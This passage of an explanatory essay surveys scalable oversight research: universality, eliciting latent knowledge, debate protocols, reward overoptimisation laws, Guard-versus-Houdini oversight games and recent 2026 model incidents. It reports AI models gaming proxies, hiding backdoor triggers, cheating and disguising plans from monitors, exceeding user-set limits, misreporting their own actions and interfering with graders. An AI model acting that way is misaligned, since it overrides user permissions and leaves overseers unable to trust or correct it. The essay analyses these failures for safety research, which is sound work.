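The left-hand side is the observer's expectation of X after learning Φ, and the right-hand side is the observer's expectation of A's estimate of X. If the observer learns that A's estimate of the chance of a leak is 90 per cent and C's is 20 per cent, the observer adopts A's figure. A is universal if, for every computation C, a version of A only slightly more powerful than C dominates C. The overseer's power therefore grows with that of the system it oversees, and capacity reappears in the definition as the complexity of C.

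### The repair to the Oversight Lemma

Let U be the true value of an action, and let the overseer A reward each action a with its estimate, E_A[U(a)]. A learner that maximizes reward will choose a1 over a2 if A's estimate for a1 is higher. Setting X = U(a1) − U(a2) in the equation shows that the observer also expects a1 to be better, even after hearing everything the learner believes.

In the earlier example of the two water plans, only the learner knew about the poisonous pipe. An observer who knew what both the learner and the overseer believed would side with the learner, so the overseer wasn't universal. A universal overseer would also have known about the pipe and rated the plan lower. Arbital's requirement that the learner be unable to predict the overseer's mistakes applied to one learner and one estimate, whereas universality requires something similar across all questions and all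 computations of a given complexity. Shah considered this the most convincing use of the idea.

The argument depends on the learner continuing to choose the higher-reward action after training ends. Suppose it has instead learned to behave well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. Before then it may contain nothing that we could call a belief about its future behaviour, so an overseer that shares all its beliefs would find nothing wrong. Christiano suggested training a second system to look for such cases by describing them ("you learn that someone has factored RSA-2048") without having to produce the factors. Hubinger also pointed out that if training turns a search for ways to betray people into something like a table of stored responses, the finished system no longer has beliefs about betrayal, so the overseer would have to dominate the whole training process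 as well as its product.

Christiano also hoped to use universality to protect the amplified system itself. If a harmful process arises among the copies, it presumably contains information about why its attack would work, and a universal filter would have that information too. Suppose an amplified system goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, and each filter check uses ten times as much computation and goes wrong once in 1,000. If three checks vote and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a million. Voting works better here than it did when copies chose among many possible actions, because good copies can agree on the answer to the filter's yes-or-no question. Inputs that make all three checks fail together remain the harder problem.

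### What the definition leaves open

Christiano called the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in the definition. It is unreasonable to say that a program that answers "yes" to everything believes Fermat's Last Theorem, because all the knowledge comes from whoever attributes the belief. But he gave no exact rule to exclude such cases. Armstrong objected that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same flaw as inferring preferences from behaviour. Christiano avoids part of this objection by making the overseer compete with every reasonable attribution, so he doesn't have to choose the correct one, but he still has to say which ones are reasonable.

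The definition also depends on who is judging. A system overseen by Alice isn't universal from Bob's standpoint unless Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows. An observer can also be wrong to trust the overseer, since people can be convinced by a wrong argument. Christiano accepted this because worries about AI safety are expectations that something bad will happen, and a universal overseer would remove one reason for having them. This conclusion is weaker than the one the Oversight Lemma was supposed to provide.

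Nobody has built an overseer and shown that it is universal. Christiano doubted that any of his candidates would qualify without further mechanisms. One difficult case is a computation that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If the room contains two people, the simulation in some sense contains facts about their moods, and the overseer has to recover those facts from the positions of atoms.

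### Information that training can't bring out

In 2020 Christiano called this difficulty "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, Alice's next words are accessible because people can wait and hear them, but her thoughts may not be, even if a model that predicts her words represents those thoughts in detail.

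People could try training such a model to report Alice's thoughts by rewarding consistent, plausible answers. But a model can also earn those rewards by working out which answer its trainers would find most believable and giving that one. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. Once a model understands its trainers well enough, this policy scores at least as well as honest reporting. It may also be simpler, since an honest reporter needs an extra mechanism to translate its picture of Alice into words. More training of the same sort would give no reason to expect the model to report honestly.

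The five public measures fit this description. People can check how content citizens say they are, but information about how much good a measure does them may be inaccessible. A model able to discover the drug might know that it would ruin people's lives, yet still answer questions about its effects in whatever way its trainers would approve. An overseer built by amplification would need to uncover what the model knew, and Christiano no longer expected this to always succeed. He wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own, because each would eventually run into knowledge it could never produce. In the terms of his 2016 scheme, the gap between accessible and inaccessible information is an obstruction.

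Christiano feared that systems with simpler goals would not face the same handicap. People need their own long-term good to be accessible, while a dangerous system needs only *some* long-term goal to be accessible. People relying on accessible measures might therefore fall behind AI systems, much as a company that tracked only what it could measure in quick experiments would lose its customers' goodwill and let its software decay. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he hadn't and was trying to identify the hard cases. He saw a little hope in using each version of a model to check the next, which returns to the step-by-step reasoning behind ALBA. A reviewer doubted that any method of extracting the information would avoid a trade-off between safety and performance.

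*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the difficulty into a more definite research problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report that information.

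### Debate and the limit on steps

Debate theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and treats a task as a list of instructions, some of which are queries to the oracle. It defines capacity as a number of computing steps and avoids attributing beliefs to anything.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves what two debaters can achieve when the honest one has only a realistic amount of computing power. Earlier theory allowed the honest debater exponential computing time. In the paper's simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the judge's answers are consistent, the honest side always wins, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

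The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, whereas the Oversight Lemma applied only to learners held below a certain capacity. But the theorem shows only that a winning honest strategy exists, and developers still have to train a debater that finds it.

Human answers vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine improves learning. The model leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

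This version needs a further assumption, because tiny errors in the estimates can add up over a long task. It assumes that if every probability in the oracle's answers shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so for a task of a million steps the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000. Even with K equal to 1, settling one disputed step takes roughly 20 million judgements under the published protocol's constants. The researchers checked a version of this theorem, with different constants, in the proof-verification language Lean.

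The honest debater also has to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large program, this means explaining why every part works. Debaters could avoid this by splitting a claim into smaller claims and arguing about only one of them. But then a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. The opponent may know there is a flaw somewhere and still lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

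*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role to that of an estimator. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

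"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover wins if it can find a stable way to split up the claim, so that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims all to be true. If the probability of each falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the probability of the conclusion falls from about 90 to about 37 per cent. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them to be true, its probability hardly changes. When every way of splitting a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, so the judge loses a correct answer but doesn't accept a wrong one.

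An earlier version of the published proof defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. They could do this because the theorem made an exact claim, whereas "aligned at capacity c" was too vague for anyone to correct in this way.

### One system and no opponent

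Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally able and that one of them has a reason to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider these assumptions possibly unrealistic and ask what a judge can verify with only one untrusted system. Other researchers had already proved that no method works for every task. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all.

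Chen and colleagues found methods for two kinds of task. One kind is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then check a sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε, so a task that tolerates errors in 1 per cent of its answers needs on the order of 100 checks. The other kind uses an oracle that is a polynomial of low degree, for which one check is enough. Their most efficient methods are secure only against a cheating system limited to polynomial time. This is a precise version of Christiano's index, because the guarantee covers only opponents within a stated computing limit.

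Requiring robustness excludes some of the tasks that motivate this research. Both the 2023 paper and *How to Avoid Debate* use the example of a long legal contract, and the earlier paper notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If a contract has 10,000 passages and one bad passage ruins it, ε must be below 1 in 10,000 and sampling saves no work. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several people the same question. This reduces random mistakes, but a cheating system would still only need to falsify the answers about one passage. A second debater helps more because it can point out the bad passage.

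None of these theorems covers Armstrong's case. They show that the result matches what the oracle's answers imply, and people supply those answers. If judges would approve of the drug at every step because they care about reported contentment, an honest debater would argue for it and win. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the oracle is wrong about some questions. A robust task tolerates a few scattered mistakes, but an error in what people value would affect every question about the drug.

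### Whether Taylor's judgement still holds

Jessica Taylor argued in 2017 that nobody could yet analyse amplification formally, and said the same of other parts of ALBA. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, informed oversight also needs a model of how people reason with limited computing power, and a theory of adversarial testing would have to compare the testers' abilities with the learner's. Taylor thought much of the difficulty arose because ALBA aligns systems that learn from feedback, while people reach conclusions by deliberating, which feedback doesn't fully explain. Christiano's claims that each part would plausibly work were also hard to act on, because they came without a model detailed enough to prove anything.

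Another participant asked Christiano how he could justify trusting a scheme with opaque learned parts. He answered that he would happily use a toaster without understanding how its designer thought, provided that the designer was less capable than him in every respect and that he had watched the designer work and tested the result. Universality is an attempt to define "less capable in every respect" when the designer is a training process. It makes clearer what Taylor's complaint about oversight is about, but the definition still relies on an informal idea of belief, and Christiano has not shown a system that meets it.

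Taylor's 2017 judgement is partly out of date, because debate theory analyses oversight without any model of how people think. It treats the person as an oracle and deliberation as a list of instructions. Its theorems therefore don't cover whether people's answers are good, or whether many small human judgements add up to wise ones. Those questions led Taylor to want a model of human reasoning, and the Bootstrapping Lemma also depends on their answers. The 2017 judgement still holds for amplification itself.

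## What trained systems show about alignment as capability rises

None of the theorems about debate predicts how a trained system will behave once it becomes more capable. Developers would like to treat a system's good behaviour at one capability level as evidence about its behaviour at the next. The contentment maximiser is an imaginary example of how this inference can fail, so it doesn't show how often real systems change in the same way. Experiments since 2022 partly answer that question.

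### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave slightly wrong rewards to agents of varying capability. They used simulators of road traffic, a city's COVID-19 policy and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and at least one proxy, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as cars' average speed instead of their average journey time, or covered only part of the road. The researchers trained the agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

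Pan and colleagues made the agents more capable by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In other tests, they trained the agents for longer, or gave them finer control or better observations. They regard all of these changes as widening the range of policies an agent can search, which is close to the idea of a set of reachable options.

In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one sudden case, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never got anywhere. The researchers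 found little warning before sudden changes like this, and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not always predict them.

In most cases, the proxies were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, even for fully trained agents whose true reward had dropped. A high correlation in ordinary behaviour therefore does not prove that further optimisation is safe.

In the other four cases, true reward didn't fall. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher on both rewards. More capability can help even under a wrong reward, and the researchers couldn't tell from the proxies in advance which ones would fail.

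They also tried flagging any new agent that would act very differently from a smaller one, which people had already checked, in the same situations. Given one acceptable agent and one bad one, the best of these detectors picked out the bad one 89 per cent of the time on one task. But every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one other task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

These findings concern results, and they confirm that a real system can pass the 2016 test at one capacity and fail it at a higher one. They provide little evidence about aims, because the reward was equally wrong at every size, and on Christiano's later definition the small agents may never have been aligned either. The agents were also far too simple to represent what their designers wanted. A language model may be able to represent this, so it could in principle notice that stopping the car defeats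 the purpose.

### How far a proxy can be trusted

Sudden drops are hard to plan for, but the decline can also be smooth enough to predict. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They treated its preferences as the truth and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons.

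Their simplest way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Larger values of n give the proxy more influence and take the chosen answers further from what the model would normally write. The researchers measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and defined the distance d as its square root. With the gold score set to zero at the start, they found that it followed the curve

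R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. At first the score rises at rate a. The slope at any distance is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), so the true reward peaks there at a value of a²/(4b). By d = a/b, twice as far out, the whole gain has disappeared. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
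| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is a measured limit on how far this proxy can be trusted. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation exists for some proxy, and a developer who has fitted a and b can calculate that amount for a particular one. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data with up to 1,000 answers, and its prediction held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

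A different curve, d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), fitted reinforcement learning better. Reinforcement learning also had to move much further from the starting model than best-of-n to achieve the same effect. A bound measured for one method therefore doesn't apply to another, even with the same proxy.

The result most relevant to Christiano's index is that true reward peaked at almost the same distance whether the language model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. If the peak generally stayed in place as models grew, developers could measure the bound on a weak system and apply it to a stronger one. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model was capable of manipulating the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for models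 that are.

They also calculated the effect of training a fresh reward model at intervals, as ALBA does when it replaces the overseer. If the total distance d is divided into k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in each, the final true reward under reinforcement learning is higher by b × d × log k. The gain arises because each reward model has to be reliable over only a short distance. It depends heavily on the assumption that a and b stay the same, which means that each new reward model scores the improved system as accurately as the last one scored its predecessor. ALBA's two lemmas are supposed to establish something close to this.

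Gao and colleagues measured results by the gold model's standard, and they say their main limitation is that labels can differ from what people really want. Armstrong's r would take the gold model's place here, and the true-reward curve could then keep rising while people's lives got worse.

### More data raises the limit slowly

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends this work to training methods that skip the reward model and adjust a language model directly on people's preferences. It reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true reward, so over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Penalising long answers, a common remedy for one kind of over-optimisation, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

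Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but couldn't say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest divergence the developers allow, σ the spread of true values among possible answers, and p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to any one question. The gain in true reward is then at most

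σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, a higher K no longer raises the ceiling. The useful amount of optimisation then grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling it requires roughly squaring pM. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, while a fit proportional to M explained only 57 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99 per cent, and the data couldn't distinguish it from the square root of log M for that proxy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root of log M fitted significantly better. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore stronger than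 the evidence for the exact formula.

Under the theorem, extra optimisation stops helping but does no harm, because the construction uses the best possible estimate of each answer's value. A trained proxy is a worse estimate and can favour bad answers. The model also draws every answer's value from a bell curve, so an option far worse than all the others, like the drug, would almost never occur. Both the theorem and the experiments are about results, and the experiments have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with retrained models.

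### When the overseer is weaker

Unlike a fixed proxy, an overseer might become more capable along with the systems it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it supervises. They set language models against each other in four games, in which a Guard oversees and a Houdini tries to defeat the oversight.

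The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins ten games out of eleven. The study measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As general ability increases, a model's rating in a game should stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. The researchers confirmed this pattern on a simple counting game before fitting lines to the other four games.

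| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

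The gap here is in general ability. Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than a coin toss, even though it makes Debate look much the safest. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked but no better at hiding their flaws, so part of the apparent advantage of attack over defence was ordinary programming skill.

Engels and colleagues also analysed oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and overseen model but creates more chances to fail. The best number of steps depends on how a Guard fares against a Houdini of the same general ability. The table below applies their formula to two invented cases. In both, the final system is 800 points above the first overseer,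 and both sides gain equally from general ability.

| Steps | Success if the overseer has a 600-point advantage at equal ability | Success if it has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 52% | Under 0.001% |

Small steps help oversight only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight at the same level of ability; otherwise they make it worse. Christiano's plan to raise capacity a little at a time depends on the same condition, and Yudkowsky's doubts about the one-day workers amount to denying that it holds. The success rates for the four games assume the best number of steps, and they fall as the gap grows.

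The prompts in these games gave the models their bad aims, so the study is evidence about whether an overseer can get good results from a system that opposes it, not about whether training produces such a system. Its projections assume that the fitted lines stay straight and that each oversight step succeeds or fails independently, but one compromised model could mislead every later overseer. A 2025 model role-playing an escape may also behave quite differently from a more capable model that is really trying to escape.

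### One model trains a stronger one

A later experiment comes closer to an actual round of the induction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain small open models and scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks per problem. They couldn't see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or submit a method that significantly damaged a model's general ability.

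For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for one benchmark alone didn't produce gains that carried over. These are encouraging signs that a training method can keep working on moderately larger models. But the researchers retrained each larger model with the method, so the experiment doesn't show that a model keeps its good behaviour as its own capability grows.

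Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best data set from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours had only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65 per cent in an automated audit for the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

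This supports the hope that each model can help align the next, but only over a very small step. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers picked the winner by its score in the same audit. Later steps may also be larger or come more often. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on an Anthropic model released in November 2026, cites an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

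An audit for deception and power seeking tests a system's aims more directly than an accuracy test does, but a model that hid its aims well could pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive later training on other tasks. They also point out that automated researchers have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Armstrong's scenario is such a failure, because it involves circumstances that nobody has considered. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because serious failures may appear only during days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

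Monitoring caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the confirmed cheating attempts became a reported result. An automated researcher that tried harder to avoid detection could train its successor on a manipulated measure, which is the sabotage Hubinger feared.

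### A more capable model that overstepped its limits

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. All reports of the decision draw on one *Wall Street Journal* article. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, sometimes continuing without asking permission or using outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

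The same change may have caused both the improvement and the failure. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up easily rarely reaches the point where going further would require breaking a rule, so its record looks good for a reason that disappears once it becomes more persistent. Similarly, a system with no opportunity to seize control looks the same as one that wouldn't want to.

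The case is relevant to both results and aims, and the public evidence doesn't separate them. The model may have exceeded its authority because it misjudged what its user had allowed, or because it put finishing the task ahead of the limits. Its inaccurate reports about its own actions are harder to attribute to a lack of skill, given how capable it is, but they could still be careless mistakes. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. A new version differs from the last in training as well as capability, so one regression can't show that capability was responsible.

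The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern in outside tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two previous OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. More hopefully, the reports show that OpenAI's own tests caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. A developer who had relied on the previous model's record would have missed them.

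### Risk ratings from one model to the next

Anthropic publishes its judgement of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) raised this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. It did the same for Mythos 5.2 in November.

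The change followed disclosures about incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which had made Anthropic less certain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes such incidents, drawing on the company's stock-market filing. An outside partner's configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions indicated otherwise. Four of the models broke into real systems, and one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

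Whether such a case counts as misalignment can depend on the definition used. The results were bad, but a model that believed it was attacking a practice target may have been trying to do what its users wanted. Under the 2016 definition, the answer depends on whether a well-meaning system of the same ability would have realised that the targets were real. The sessions involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which may have given the models many chances to notice. Anthropic seems to have found the question difficult. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents came from the configuration error and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter.

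In the August report, Anthropic also explains the reasoning behind the rating. It argues that its experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also cites experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale, as they did for the larger networks in the highway experiment. Direct tests are less vulnerable to this problem than a record of earlier models because they are run on the system at its present capacity, but they don't cover the next system.

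Outside scrutiny of the ratings has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. thezvi also tentatively accepted the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but complained that Anthropic's judgements about these risk categories ultimately rest on "vibes". A rating that stays at "low" across three releases is weak evidence that the risk stayed the same, since the word covers a wide range and nobody has said what measurement would change the rating.

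Tests may also become less informative as models improve. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that more capable models had become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned aims, and that models had tried to interfere with the systems that grade them. Companies have legal reasons to list risks broadly in such documents. But if the warning is right, the same good score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more capable.

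In November Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models, which was due to start that month, until January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and raise its alignment standards before training began. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay resembles ALBA's rule that developers should have an adequate overseer ready before they raise the capacity limit.
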